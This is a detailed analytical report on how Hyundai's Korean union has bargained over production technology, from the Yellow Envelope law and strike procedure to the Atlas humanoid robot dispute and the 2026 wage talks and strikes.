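Under the Yellow Envelope law, a company now also counts as the employer of subcontracted workers for bargaining purposes if it has real and specific control over their working conditions, even without a contract between them. By July, according to 양주열, labour commissions had told most client companies in such cases to bargain at least over safety or the working environment, though the courts had not yet made a final ruling.

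### The steps to a lawful strike

Under the Supreme Court's conditions, a strike is lawful only if a body entitled to bargain calls it, it aims to improve working conditions through bargaining, the employer has refused a specific demand, and the strikers respect the employer's property and avoid violence (노호창, 2023). The union must also follow the statutory procedure, which normally includes a members' vote.

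After talks fail, the union applies to the labour relations commission for mediation. In an ordinary private business, the mediators have ten days, which the two sides can agree to extend. The union may strike if the mediators suspend mediation because they see no prospect of a settlement, or if the period ends without a result. Hyundai's union gained the right to strike ten days after it applied.

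The union also needs a majority of all its members, not just those who vote, to support a strike in a direct, secret ballot. It can hold the ballot during mediation, as Hyundai's union did in June.

Following these steps does not make a strike lawful if its purpose is improper. If a strike has several aims, the courts judge it by the main one. They treat the whole strike as unlawful if the union would not have walked out without the improper demand. Hyundai's union had a large pay claim in 2026, so it could probably strike lawfully with a robot demand in the same package, provided pay was a real reason for the strike.

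The peace obligation, as Korean lawyers call it, also restricted the union, because it bars strikes to change what a collective agreement already settles while that agreement is in force. In a wage-only year, a strike to turn the technology clause into a veto would probably have broken that rule. The union could more safely ask for a separate promise on jobs or consultation and use a lawful pay strike to press the company.

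## How earlier changes in production were negotiated

Under Korean law, a union's say over new machinery depends mostly on bargaining, so Hyundai's past agreements are a better guide to a dispute over robots than the statutes. Since 2019 management has sought to shrink the production workforce, change how parts are supplied to the line, cast car bodies in large pieces and demolish two ageing sections of the Ulsan complex. The union accepted all of these changes, and its members usually got something in return, but seldom a promise about how many jobs would remain.

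### The 20 percent estimate

In 2019 the joint committee's outside advisers forecast that about 20 percent of manufacturing jobs would disappear by 2025. The union agreed to rely on natural attrition "as much as possible", in Woo and Kim's words, although it could have refused to accept a smaller workforce and made it very hard to move people between jobs. This agreement was weaker than a ban on dismissals. The union also put retraining on the agenda, which Kim considered unusual. Some of those involved wanted Hyundai to make batteries, motors and parts for self-driving cars itself, which would have created jobs for retrained workers.

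In 2020 the union proposed that Hyundai keep building 1.74 million cars a year in Korea and bring work back from its overseas plants. Such a guarantee helps protect jobs against a transfer of production to Georgia, but is much less useful against robots in Ulsan, because it protects jobs only while each car takes about the same amount of labour to build.

That year's pay round began with discussion of a raise of 120,304 won a month and ended in the first wage freeze in 11 years, which 52.8 percent of voters approved. Kim's *"Wage Freeze for Employment" Changed Hyundai Motor Union* presented the freeze as a sacrifice to protect jobs. The pandemic had also sharply reduced car sales, so the freeze was not simply a concession in exchange for protection against new technology.

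The union had 49,598 members at that vote and 39,638 when it balloted them in August 2026, a fall of 20 percent. This matches the forecast partly by luck, because the advisers were predicting the fall in factory jobs by 2025, and the union also represents office and research staff. The fall does not prove that technology removed the jobs, because the company and the union had planned for a smaller workforce, and the company then left many retired workers' posts empty.

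### One-Kit and mixed production lines

One-Kit is a form of kitting, in which someone collects the parts for one car beforehand and sends them to the line as a set. In an ordinary car plant, assembly workers pick the parts for each car from racks beside the line. With kitting, they spend less time searching, and the line can handle more models because the racks no longer have to hold every variant. Collecting the sets is similar to parts sequencing, the first job the Group plans to give Atlas.

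Management wanted to introduce One-Kit at Ulsan Plant 3, where it would reduce the number of workers needed and move some of those who remained to new posts. The union could withhold its consent to those moves. According to Woo and Kim, many older members disliked reassignment because they preferred familiar work, but the union had come to see quick adaptation as the way to avoid mass layoffs. Its members had even test-driven Teslas to assess the competition. Woo and Kim mention no payment or hiring promise specifically for One-Kit and don't say how many jobs were at stake. In return, the union had the broader understanding that the company would rely on attrition and retraining.

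Production in Korea was slow to change after the consent in 2020. KED Global's *Batch production*, from March 2021, reports that Hyundai was already building many models in small batches at its plants in the United States, China and Brazil, but not in Korea, largely because the union objected. Workers feared that mixed lines would increase their workload and reduce the number of lines the company needed. A year later, KED Global reported that Hyundai planned to start mixed production at Plant 3 in August 2022, after refitting the plant twice, and to extend it to other Korean factories if it worked.

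This was probably the same project as One-Kit, since both involved the same plant, and kitting suits a line that builds many models. If so, more than two years passed between the union's consent in principle and the planned start. The refits and the pandemic may account for some of that time, but mixed production is still the clearest case of the union holding back a method that Hyundai was using freely abroad.

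### Hypercasting

Hypercasting is Hyundai's name for casting large sections of a car body in one piece instead of welding together many smaller parts. Management wanted to use it to lower the cost of electric cars. In the 2023 settlement, the union accepted its introduction from 2026.

Hypercasting was one item in a large package, and the union could reject the whole package or strike. Asiae reported that some analysts thought a strike on the scale of those in 2016 and 2017 might cost Hyundai up to 1 trillion won in operating profit. The package raised members' base pay by 111,000 won a month and gave them a bonus of 300 percent of base pay plus 8 million won, both records. The company also promised to hire 800 technical workers and dropped its flat opposition to discussing a later retirement age.

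Asiae describes no protection for workers whose jobs the casting machines might replace. One reason may be the age of the voters. Technical workers turned out in large numbers, and many of them cared most about the retirement age. The casting method arrives in 2026, so workers who expect to retire that year have little to fear from it.

In June 2024, Hyundai and its union agreed that the company would hire 1,100 new production workers over 2025 and 2026, including 300 it had already promised, according to Lokmat Times' *Hyundai Motor, labour union agree to hire 1,100 new plant workers*. About 2,000 production workers were retiring each year, so the agreed hiring would replace little more than a quarter of them.

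Hypercasting shows that the union will accept a named technology years before it arrives, as part of a good pay deal. But it is a weaker precedent for Atlas than it seems, because casting mainly replaces other machines. Robots already do most of the body welding in modern car plants, while the Group wants Atlas for work that people still do by hand.

### The deal on Plant 1 and Line 42

The largest of these negotiations concerned Ulsan Plant 1 and Line 42, the second line of Plant 4. They make the Ioniq 5 and Kona electric cars and the Porter, a small truck, among other models. Management wanted to demolish the plant and the line from September 2027 and build a more automated factory that could switch between models.

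In July 2022 the union accepted new investment in the Korean plants, under an agreement that also provided for the new electric vehicle plant and measures to secure employment (Kim, Park and colleagues, *Hyundai Motor to build 1st Korea plant in 29 years*, 2022). By mid-June 2026 neither side objected to the rebuilding, but they were arguing over how to protect jobs while it went on, according to 이데일리's *3년 4개월 쉬고 고용은 보장?* (2026).

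The Employment Stability Committee, which settles transfers, discussed the rebuilding at its fourth session on 18 June. It met again on 24 and 25 June, and the union and management reached a deal on 26 June, the same week union members authorised a strike. The union could refuse to agree to the transfers, and management would then have had trouble emptying the lines in an orderly way.

Herald Business reports that workers born in 1966, 1967 and 1968 come first in the three rounds of priority transfers. Anyone from the two sites who wants to move to the new electric vehicle plant also gets priority there, depending on how the plant is running. The company will relax the conditions on age and time in a post and waive the restrictions on people in core technical jobs.

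The right to return to the rebuilt factory matters much more to younger workers than to the oldest ones. Forty months from September 2027 is early 2031. At the present retirement age of 60, everyone born in 1970 or earlier will have left by then, unless the union wins the later retirement age it has been asking for. For the oldest workers, the useful part of the deal is the first choice of where to work until they retire.

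The two sides did not settle what happens to pay during those 40 months. The union wanted members to keep their existing jobs and wages throughout, if necessary on paid leave. Management said that paid leave for the whole period would raise labour costs and disrupt production. It preferred a short stoppage, with transfers and more work at other plants. The two sides agreed to return to the question later, taking into account production volumes, the demolition timetable and what happened when Hyundai closed engine and transmission lines. For example, in 2024 Hyundai stopped making the small Kappa petrol engine in Korea and passed the work to Hyundai Wia, an affiliate, and other suppliers, 헤럴드경제 reports.

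### Critics and the comparison with Kia

Some members complained that the leadership had settled too quickly, without consulting the rank and file and just as the strike vote gave the union more bargaining power. Some shop-floor groups wanted a separate vote, because the rebuilding would determine where the affected employees worked and what they built. Critics also objected that the deal did not specify how many people would be hired or which models the rebuilt factory would make.

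The sharpest complaint was that Kia's workers had gotten a better deal. A union official told Herald Business that Kia's deal guaranteed up to two years of paid leave when the company built a new factory for purpose-built vehicles, which are vans that customers can adapt to different uses. The official said Hyundai's deal had fallen back to the terms of the engine and transmission closures, and would set the standard for later rebuilding projects at Ulsan because it covered the first of them. Herald Business expected the leadership to defend the deal by pointing to the transfer priority and the right to return.

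Kia's union negotiated a larger workforce for the company's first Korean EV plant, at Hwaseong. KED Global's *Kia to break ground on new Korean EV plant in March* (2023) reports that Kia planned to run the plant with 578 people, while the union asked for 838. After 17 sessions over about a year, they agreed on 759, so Kia moved about 70 percent of the way to the union's figure. Kia also promised to make some electric drive components there, which gave the plant more work.

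The paid leave is harder to confirm. KED Global's account of that deal does not mention it, and the union official may have been thinking of Kia's second factory for these vehicles. Asia Economy's *Kia Plans Large PBV Factory Construction in Hwaseong* reports that Kia was considering building it on the site of an existing factory. Workers there, like those at Ulsan, would have needed somewhere to go during construction.

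The comparison also leaves out a difference in bargaining power. Kia wanted to start mass production in July 2025 and could not accept a long delay, so its managers made concessions on staffing, whereas Hyundai's demolition was still more than a year away. But the critics are right that the union gave up some of its leverage by accepting the demolition date before it had secured pay for the shutdown.

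The union still has some leverage. The collective agreement probably comes up for renegotiation in 2027. If those talks begin in the spring, as the 2026 talks did, the union can bring up shutdown pay before demolition begins. It would then also have a legal way to strike.

KED Global also reports that Hyundai and Kia need their unions' consent for key decisions such as new projects and factory consolidation. It does not quote a contract clause, so the report does not establish what the Hyundai contract requires. Still, Kia's managers probably would not have gone through 17 sessions and added 181 jobs if they had felt free to open the factory without an agreement.

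### Where the cars will go

On 23 October the committee reached a further agreement on where Hyundai would build its cars during the rebuilding. The agreement made the transfer rights more useful, because workers gain little from a right to move to another plant if that plant has no work.

Management made its largest concession on the Palisade hybrid. It had proposed moving production of 200,000 a year to the United States but settled for 74,000, according to 정 (2026), in *현대차, 울산공장 재건축 최종 합의…美 생산 이관 물량 7.4만대 확정*. The new Kona will go to Plants 2 and 3 during 2027. The Ioniq 5 will move to the electric vehicle plant in September 2027, when demolition is due to begin, and the electric vehicle plant will then run two shifts. That plant will also build an extended-range version of the Genesis GV70, an SUV that Hyundai had considered building in America.

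The union also won protections for individual plants. The Asan plant will take over some export production of the Avante, a compact saloon, from Ulsan Plant 3, but Plant 3 can reclaim the work if its own output falls below an agreed level. Plant 4 will have priority to build the next Palisade.

These terms address part of the June criticism, since workers now know much more about which models the other plants will build. However, 정 lists no term on pay during the shutdown. 이데일리 also notes that Hyundai may raise its fixed costs by promising both production and new hiring in Korea.

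### The rebuilt plant and robots

As these accounts describe them, neither agreement mentions humanoid robots, but the rebuilt factory is the Korean site where the June deal could matter most for them. The Group wants Atlas to assemble components by 2030, and the factory should open soon afterwards. In July, *현대차 울산공장 '미래 모빌리티 기지'로 재편···EV 생산·AI 전환* (황, 2026) described a plan to make Ulsan an AI-based "smart factory" and replace old lines with new ones. Some union members already feared job cuts, forced transfers and changes in the intensity of work there.

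The right to return would give former workers limited protection, because it puts them ahead of others for the available places, but the number of places depends on management's plan for running the factory. The June deal provides for a shortage of returning workers, but Herald Business describes no rule for what happens if more people want to return than the factory needs. If Atlas took over the parts sorting, Hyundai could follow the order of priority and still have too few jobs for everyone who wanted to return.

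The October promises have a similar weakness. They keep car production in Korea without setting how many people will build each car. The June deal therefore protects jobs when work moves between factories, but protects them only indirectly against robots. To protect jobs against Atlas, the union would need a staffing figure like Kia's, and would have to win it before the company settled the layout and ordered the equipment.

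### When the union stopped a line

Before Hyundai mass-produces a new model, the company and the union's shop-floor delegates hold "man-hour" talks on how many people the line needs. At Ulsan's Plant 5, which builds Genesis luxury cars, the company tried to put a test version of the G80 hybrid on the line before those talks had finished. The delegates blocked it, and part of the line stopped on 2 November 2026.

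The company said that the delegates had refused to discuss staffing and announced that it would not pay anyone in the Genesis assembly department for the time lost. The union side objected that management had acted alone, and workers feared that the new model would mean fewer jobs (최, 2026, *현대차 울산 제네시스 생산라인 멈춰⋯신차 투입 두고 노사 충돌*). The line restarted at 5 p.m. the next day. By then the company had put the test car on hold and agreed to staffing talks, though it would withhold pay for what it counted as 24 hours and 25 minutes (김, 2026, *현대차 울산공장 제네시스 생산라인, 이틀 만에 재가동*).

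The delegates wanted an agreement on the number of workers before the G80 hybrid came into the factory, but they were not trying to keep it out permanently. A trial of Atlas could face the same obstacle even if the collective agreement gives the union no veto, because a robot that does part of a worker's job also changes how many workers the line needs.

The union did not permanently keep a new technology out of the Korean plants in any of these cases. It delayed mixed production for a long time, but in every other case it agreed in exchange for pay, hiring, transfer rights or cars to build. Even its successful bargains mostly determined who would move and how they would leave, and the workforce kept shrinking. That was bearable while thousands of members were reaching retirement anyway. Hyundai could introduce Atlas in the same way, replacing some retired workers with robots without dismissing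 anyone.

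## The January warning and the arguments behind it

The union had usually accepted new technology if it got something in return, so its blunt first public response to Atlas was surprising. On 22 January 2026, 17 days after the Group presented its plan, the union told members in a newsletter that the robots would bring "employment shocks". It warned that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management, according to the Reuters reporters Yang and Jin, who saw the text.

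The newsletter also discussed Hyundai's share price, which rose from 308,500 won on 6 January to 510,000 won on 23 January, a gain of about 65 percent. 김 reports that the union said the price rose because investors now valued Hyundai as a robot and AI company, although its main business was still making and selling cars. Hyundai had become the third most valuable company on the Korean stock market, and the union said it did not know "whether to laugh or cry", according to The Asia Business Daily.

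The union was just as angry about Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia. According to The Korea Times (2026), the union said the plant's capacity would rise from below 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, and took this as proof that Hyundai meant to move Korean production abroad. heise online's *Union mobilizes against the use of humanoid robots at Hyundai* gives the same figures for production rather than capacity, and the union may have meant production by the lower figure. The union added that it would fight to the end if management wanted to wreck labour relations.

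### A refusal with a condition

Some reports presented the warning as a flat refusal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026) quotes the union as saying that "not a single Atlas robot will be permitted onto the factory floor". That quotation leaves out the condition, though the article later quotes the union's objection to a "unilateral push".

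By demanding an agreement instead of refusing robots outright, the union left room to accept them in exchange for jobs, pay or hiring, as it had accepted casting machines in 2023. Its statement that workers would not welcome Atlas under any circumstances can be read as a refusal, but members can dislike a machine and still vote for a deal that includes it.

It is also unclear which workplaces the union meant. Yang and Jin quote it as saying only "the workplace", while Break News' *현대차 노조, 결사항전 예고* (2026) describes the same warning as applying to production sites in Korea. If Break News is right, the union was not claiming a veto over the robots in Georgia, although it plainly objected to the plan there.

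A week later the branch's parent body, the Korean Metal Workers' Union, described the demand in milder terms. The branch had complained that management was "bypassing" it over Atlas and had asked for discussions under the collective agreement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*. Here the union side did rely on the contract, but to claim talks, a weaker right than the right of consent claimed in the newsletter.

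### Three workers and one robot

The union argued that, at an average salary of 100 million won, the three people needed to staff one post for 24 hours cost 300 million won a year, whereas a robot costs only its upkeep after Hyundai buys it. The union called this a good excuse for capitalists seeking to maximise profits.

*When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union also estimated that one Atlas would cost two to three years of a production worker's pay, plus about 14 million won ($9,500) a year in upkeep. Based on the union's salary figure, the purchase price would be 200 to 300 million won. The Korea Times also gives 14 million won for upkeep, but as an upper limit and without naming a source. heise online attributes the figure to the union, so it may have no independent support.

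Outside estimates of the price are close to the bottom of the union's range. In January, The Asia Business Daily reported a financial-sector estimate of about $130,000, or roughly 200 million won. In May, The Investor cited industry estimates that each Atlas would cost $130,000 to $140,000 to make in early mass production, falling to about $30,000 once total output passed 50,000 robots. These are production costs, and a selling price would normally be higher. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gives similar figures without calling them estimates, but Hyundai Motor Group (2026) gave no unit cost in the slides it showed investors that month.

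The cheaper robot is still years away. The Group wants about 25,000 robots for its own factories, only half of the 50,000 needed. Even if the planned American factory made nothing but Atlas and ran at its full capacity of 30,000 a year from the start of 2028, it would not reach 50,000 until late 2029.

The table below shows how long a robot would take to pay for itself based on these estimates, assuming a salary of 100 million won per worker and upkeep of 14 million won a year. It excludes installation and financing costs.

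| Work the robot takes over | Payback at 200 million won | Payback at 45 million won ($30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, around the clock | 8 months | 2 months |
| Two workers, on two shifts | 13 months | 3 months |
| One worker | 28 months | 6 months |
| Half of one worker's job | 67 months | 15 months |

The union used the first row, which is the most favourable to the robot. The three-worker figure makes sense only for a factory that runs all night, because a robot that sorts parts has little to do when the assembly line is stopped. At a plant with two shifts, as the new one at Ulsan will have, the robot would replace two people at most.

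The figures are also based on Atlas working as fast and as reliably as a person. The Group says Atlas can work continuously because it changes its own batteries, but it may still be slow or need frequent help. According to the investor slides, the inspection robot Spot works for 3,000 hours between human interventions, but they give no such figure for Atlas. They also list an average payback period of two years, but this appears among figures on Boston Dynamics' existing customers, so it too seems to be about Spot.

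The most detailed factory record for a humanoid in these reports is for a different robot, Figure 02, which the American company Figure AI tested at a BMW plant. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it worked ten hours a day on weekdays for 11 months and ran for 1,250 hours in total. Those numbers are hard to reconcile, because 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour days, about half the weekdays in 11 months. A person on a 40-hour week would work about 1,900 hours in that time, before subtracting holidays. The robot handled 90,000 parts, or one every 50 seconds while it was running. The newspaper does not give a human worker's pace for the same job or say how many people had to look after the robot.

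Atlas is newer and may do much better, but the trial's results are far from one robot replacing three workers. The Group also plans to use Atlas only for parts sequencing in the first two years. If it replaced a worker who also checks deliveries, deals with missing parts or helps a colleague, someone else would have to do some of that work.

The union's calculation also leaves out the cost of fitting the robot into the factory and paying people to train and supervise it. But workers cost more than their salaries, because employers also pay for pensions and insurance.

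The union therefore probably overstated the saving from each robot, at least for the early years, but its argument doesn't depend on each robot replacing three workers. Assuming an Atlas lasts five years, it would have to do slightly more than half of one worker's job to cover its estimated price and upkeep. At the later cost of $30,000, less than a quarter would be enough. If Atlas needed constant human attention, though, it might not meet even these targets.

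### The company's case for Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group presents Atlas mainly as a way to make factory work safer and less tiring. The short version of its January release says the robot "reduces human physical burden by performing higher-risk tasks". The full release describes "human-centered automation", in which robots would do the heavy or dangerous jobs while people kept full control and spent their time training and overseeing them.

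At CES, before the union issued its warning, Vice Chair Chang Jae-hoon answered the question about jobs. He said the Group would use robots for dangerous and repetitive work that people do not want, and that the robots would create new kinds of work, The Asia Business Daily reports. The company also told The Korea Times that humanoids would improve overall labour efficiency.

The safety argument is stronger for some of the planned jobs than for others. A robot that can lift 50 kilograms could spare people back injuries. Parts sequencing is repetitive but not obviously dangerous, and the component assembly planned for 2030 is ordinary car plant work. The promise of new work is hard to assess without numbers, but if one person can oversee ten robots, there will be too few new jobs to replace the old ones.

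In May the Group gave investors a more commercial explanation. It said in its slides that Boston Dynamics is starting in industry because factories offer repeatable environments, repetitive tasks and a "clear ROI model", meaning a predictable return on the money spent. This is consistent with the January release, since a robot can both make work safer and save on wages, but it supports the union's belief that labour costs were part of the plan.

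Korea JoongAng Daily added its own warning that Hyundai would fall behind competitors while it dealt with obstacles from its union. It reported that Tesla was already testing its Optimus humanoid on logistics work at its Texas factory and planned to begin mass production in 2026, on a line meant to make 1 million a year. Tesla has no company-wide union. The Chinese company UBTech had put its Walker S1 robot into a BYD car factory for training in 2024, had placed dozens more at plants run by Geely, Volkswagen and Audi, and had more than 500 advance orders.

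Hyundai has reason to worry about these rivals because it wants to sell robots as well as use them. But the union had not slowed it down. The Group had set its 2028 starting date before the union said anything, and had chosen a factory where the Korean union has no established say. Most of the rivals' robots were also still in trials or training. A delay at Ulsan could later deny Hyundai a large site for testing Atlas and collecting data, though it would still have its American plants.

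### The president, the ILO and the robot industry

On 29 January, President Lee Jae-myung told his senior aides, without naming Hyundai, that a union seemed to have announced that it would keep robots out of production sites. He compared this to the machine-breaking that followed the steam engine, and said that once the "massive wagon" starts rolling, "we cannot stop it" (The Korea Times, *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era*, 2026).

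He also said he thought the opposition was a bargaining strategy rather than genuine. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to machine-breakers, since a union that is bargaining expects the machines to come and wants to influence the terms. He was more sympathetic about the consequences, warning that robot owners could grow enormously rich while most people struggled to find work. He called for a serious discussion of a "basic society", his term for a state that guarantees everyone a decent minimum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots, Lee Says "The Massive Wheel Cannot Be Avoided"* (2026).

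The Metal Workers' Union replied the same day by asking whether the state's role was just to let the cart roll. It rejected the comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 1800s. The union said its Hyundai branch had asked for negotiations because it expected Atlas to affect safety, working methods and job security. The president had proposed helping society as a whole later, but the union wanted terms for particular factories before the robots arrived.

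Lee Sang-heon, who directs employment policy at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, also called the union's stance a "typical bargaining tactic". He recommended coexisting with robots and providing retraining and new posts for the workers affected, according to People Matters' *Hyundai’s humanoids plan sparks union protests, ILO director urges workers to 'coexist'*. He argued that companies would still need skilled people to run and maintain the machines, and that preserving jobs without meaningful work could harm the next generation's prospects.

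That advice is less hostile to the union than it sounds. Kyunghyang reporter Lee notes that the same director has defended the Luddites in a book, arguing that they were fighting poverty and political indifference rather than machines. The ILO itself considers workplace consultation essential if AI is to improve both productivity and working conditions. The union was asking for more than consultation, but the ILO's position does not support a company bringing in robots without talking to its workers first.

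Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, told Korea JoongAng Daily that it was good to have Korea's strong unions "on board". She wanted them to understand that automation would support their members. She too was recommending cooperation, but she assumed that members would benefit, which the union doubted.

Many members of the public were harsher online, where they called the union's members "21st-century Luddites", revived the old label "aristocratic union", and blamed them when the share price began to fall. In its second newsletter, on 29 January, the union answered the charge of selfishness by asking whether it should say nothing about robots and the loss of production to overseas plants when nobody had offered an alternative.

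### Humanoids at BMW and Mercedes-Benz

Korea JoongAng Daily also claimed that even strong European unions had not significantly hindered humanoids. Its first example was BMW's trial of Figure 02, which took place in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW is a German company, but a trial in the United States is not evidence of how European unions respond.

The second example is at least in Europe. Mercedes-Benz was testing Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, in logistics and production at its plant in Kecskemét, Hungary. But one trial is weak evidence about Europe as a whole, and the newspaper doesn't report what the union there thought of it or whether management had made any promises about jobs.

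Bieller offered better support for the claim when she said that German unions understood the benefits of humanoids and were supportive. But she speaks for robot makers, and she gave only a general impression, without citing a particular factory. Even if she is right, the German companies may have won that support by discussing the robots with their workers beforehand, in which case their example would support the Hyundai union's demand.

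### Why the union acted so early

The union issued its warning about two years before Atlas was due to start work anywhere, when Hyundai had made no decision about its Korean plants. Its second newsletter gives the clearest explanation of this timing. The union expected Hyundai to move production first to overseas plants that could take robots, then leave Korean factories idle as work ran short, and finally replace them with new factories built for robots or for as much automation as possible. In that case, Korean workers could lose their jobs before any humanoid reached Ulsan, and a union that waited for the robots would have very little bargaining power left.

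Some later events fit this prediction. In May the Group named Kia's factory in Georgia as the second plant to get Atlas, from the second half of 2029, so the first two plants are both American. The plan for a more automated factory at Ulsan also fits. However, US tariffs gave Hyundai a strong reason to build more cars in America with or without robots. The new electric vehicle plant and the October deal on the Palisade also both keep work in Korea. The union was right about where Atlas would go first, but there is much less evidence that Hyundai meant to empty its Korean plants.

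The union also feared a project called DF247, a "dark factory" that would run day and night without people or lights. It said the Group's leaders had discussed the project at a strategy forum on 7 January, and that there was "no place for humans anywhere in the plan". This account comes from the union and does not establish that anyone had approved such a factory for Korea. But it helps explain the cost argument, because a dark factory is the only place where a robot could really take over three shifts.

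A more general argument for speaking up early is that by the time the effect on jobs is obvious, a company has usually bought the equipment and reorganised the work around it. Song Gwan-cheol, a researcher at the Korea Labor and Society Institute, told the Kyunghyang reporter that technologies which seemed trivial when they arrived had later replaced jobs. In Song's survey of call-centre workers, only 1.5 percent said that management had consulted workers about bringing in AI agents.

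The union had another reason not to wait, because pay talks were due in the spring and the collective agreement would probably reopen in 2027, a year before Atlas started work. If it had waited until the robots were running in Georgia, it might have missed both rounds. By January the rising share price had also made Atlas national news, so a newsletter for car workers could get a reply from the president within a week. The president and the ILO director were probably right that the warning was a bargaining move, and the union could still settle later for much less than a veto.

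## How robots entered the 2026 talks and strikes

In the spring, the union turned its warning into a formal demand for the year's wage talks but softened the wording. It asked for "guarantees on employment and working conditions" related to AI rather than claiming a right of consent, as Choi reported in June. The talks then failed, and the union struck for 60 hours in July and August.

### The spring demands

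Union delegates settled their list of demands at a special meeting in Ulsan on 16 April, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union*. The most expensive demand was a performance bonus equal to 30 percent of Hyundai's 2025 net profit, or about 3.1 trillion won ($2 billion). The union wanted Hyundai to share this bonus among its own employees and the subcontractors' workers in its plants. The union also asked Hyundai to raise monthly base pay by 149,600 won ($100), on top of seniority raises, and to increase a separate regular bonus from 750 to 800 percent of monthly base pay.

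Many of the union's other demands concerned older workers, past disputes and staffing. The union asked Hyundai to raise the retirement age from 60 to as high as 65, in step with the state pension age, and to abolish the wage-peak system, under which pay falls or freezes in the last years before retirement. It also asked the company to take back dismissed union members, drop its damages claims over union activities, shorten working hours without speeding up the work, and replace people who leave with regular employees.

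The newspaper's April summary has no separate item on AI. It mentions robots only to explain why the union wanted a full monthly salary, which would keep pay steady if automation reduced working hours. By 5 May, the day before the first meeting, Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026) described the package as including demands on AI and humanoid robots. Either the summary left these demands out, or the union added them in the following three weeks.

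Financial News also warned in its headline that the cost of bonuses could block the adoption of AI and robots. The concern was partly financial. The union was asking for more than Hyundai's entire first-quarter operating profit of 2.5 trillion won, and business leaders told the newspaper that a sharp rise in labour costs could disrupt the Group's investment plans.

### A guarantee rather than a veto

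The most specific accounts of the AI demand describe it as a guarantee of employment and working conditions following the introduction of AI. This is a translation of the Korean in 양 (2026), *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*, and Choi's English is almost the same. By August the union was also asking for compulsory prior consultation on AI and robots. In the spring, Kia's union had similarly asked for compulsory consultation whenever the company introduced new technology or machines, and for a guarantee of total employment. As these reports describe the demands, neither union asked for a right of consent.

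Some reporters wrote that the union wanted a veto. The summary of *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) has the workers "demanding a veto over the robots", but the article says only that they wanted a say in how AI and automation reach the line. *Hyundai Motor Company Faces Second Failed Mediation, Strike Looms* (Financial News, 2026) offers better evidence for a veto. It reports that the union had put the use of Atlas on production lines on the bargaining agenda and said it could not accept robots without an agreement. The union therefore still held its January position in late June. But a union can repeat a position in talks without writing it into a demand, and the same newspaper's account of the demands two weeks earlier mentions only the guarantee. The union probably never submitted a written demand for a veto, though the press gives the demand only as a short phrase and the full text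 could be stricter.

The guarantee was still a large demand. According to Lee in The Korea Times, the union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not cause job losses or worsen conditions. Hyundai could have accepted that and still reduced its workforce by leaving retired workers' posts empty, as it had since 2019. But the union also demanded that the company replace everyone who left. If Hyundai had granted both demands in full, bringing Atlas into Ulsan would have saved no wages there unless the company built more cars. Because Hyundai expects robots to pay for themselves, this would have deterred it from using them almost as much as a veto.

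A guarantee was also on firmer legal ground than a demand to keep machines out.

### From the first meeting to the strike vote

The talks opened on 6 May and ran for eleven sessions without a pay offer. On 12 June the union declared a breakdown because management would not make a single proposal covering its claims. The union was especially angry about a package of 12 demands, which it called the minimum conditions for progress. Choi does not list the 12, so it is unclear whether they included the AI guarantee. Lee Jong-cheol, the union's leader, said that working-level talks and the Employment Stability Committee would continue, which is why the two sides could still agree two weeks later on rebuilding Plant 1 and Line 42.

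On 24 June, 92.03 percent of the members who voted backed a strike, or 86.65 percent of all 39,668 members. Together these figures imply a turnout of about 94 percent, although Stan applies the 92 percent to the whole membership. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on robots, because the strike was in support of the whole list of demands, and someone who cared only about the bonus would have voted the same way as someone who feared Atlas.

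The state mediators held sessions on 19 and 25 June and then gave up, which completed the legal steps. Four days later Choi Young-il, the chief executive responsible for Hyundai's Korean production, went to the union's office and asked it to resume talks. He cited a fall in operating profit in 2025 and a weak first half of 2026, according to 양 (2026), in *현대차, 노조에 교섭 재개 요청···30일 쟁대위 예정대로*. The union agreed to talk but launched its strike committee on 30 June as planned, and its members began refusing weekend overtime.

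Management made its first pay offer in the sessions of 2 and 6 July. 양 reported on 7 July that the two sides had agreed on several items, including a joint response to AI and other new technologies, consultation on new businesses and how to staff them, and bringing production of key electric-car parts in-house. The main disputes at that point were the retirement age and new hiring. On 8 July management raised its pay offer, and the two sides agreed to commission a joint study of the monthly salary. The union considered the offer too low and called its first strikes for the following week.

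### Sixty hours of strikes

The union first struck for two hours per shift, then for four, with a break for the summer holiday in the first week of August. Money Today's *Hyundai Motor Union to Proceed with Additional Strikes Starting Tomorrow* (2026) reported that on 18 August the union announced more partial strikes from the next day and a full strike on 21 August. The full strike was the first in ten years. Workers at Hyundai, Kia and their suppliers planned a rally outside Hyundai's Seoul headquarters that afternoon, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor union strikes over wages and retirement age* (2026).

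| Dates | Stoppage per shift | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 2 hours a day | 6 |
| 20–22 July | 4 hours a day | 12 |
| 29–31 July | 4 hours a day | 12 |
| August, partial strikes | 4 hours on 12 August; other days varied or unreported | 22 |
| 21 August | 8 hours | 8 |
| Total | | 60 |

The July dates come from 설, and the 22 hours for August are the total minus the July hours. The union had also planned four-hour strikes for 24 and 25 August but postponed them when talks resumed.

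Each worker was on strike for 60 hours, but the production lines lost 120 hours because both the morning and afternoon shifts stopped, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026). Hyundai's Korean plants build about 460 vehicles an hour, so the lost production comes to 55,200 vehicles. The news agency Yonhap gave the same figure and put lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.5 billion). The full strike accounts for only about 7,400 of the 55,200 vehicles. Financial News puts the total slightly lower, at 54,000.

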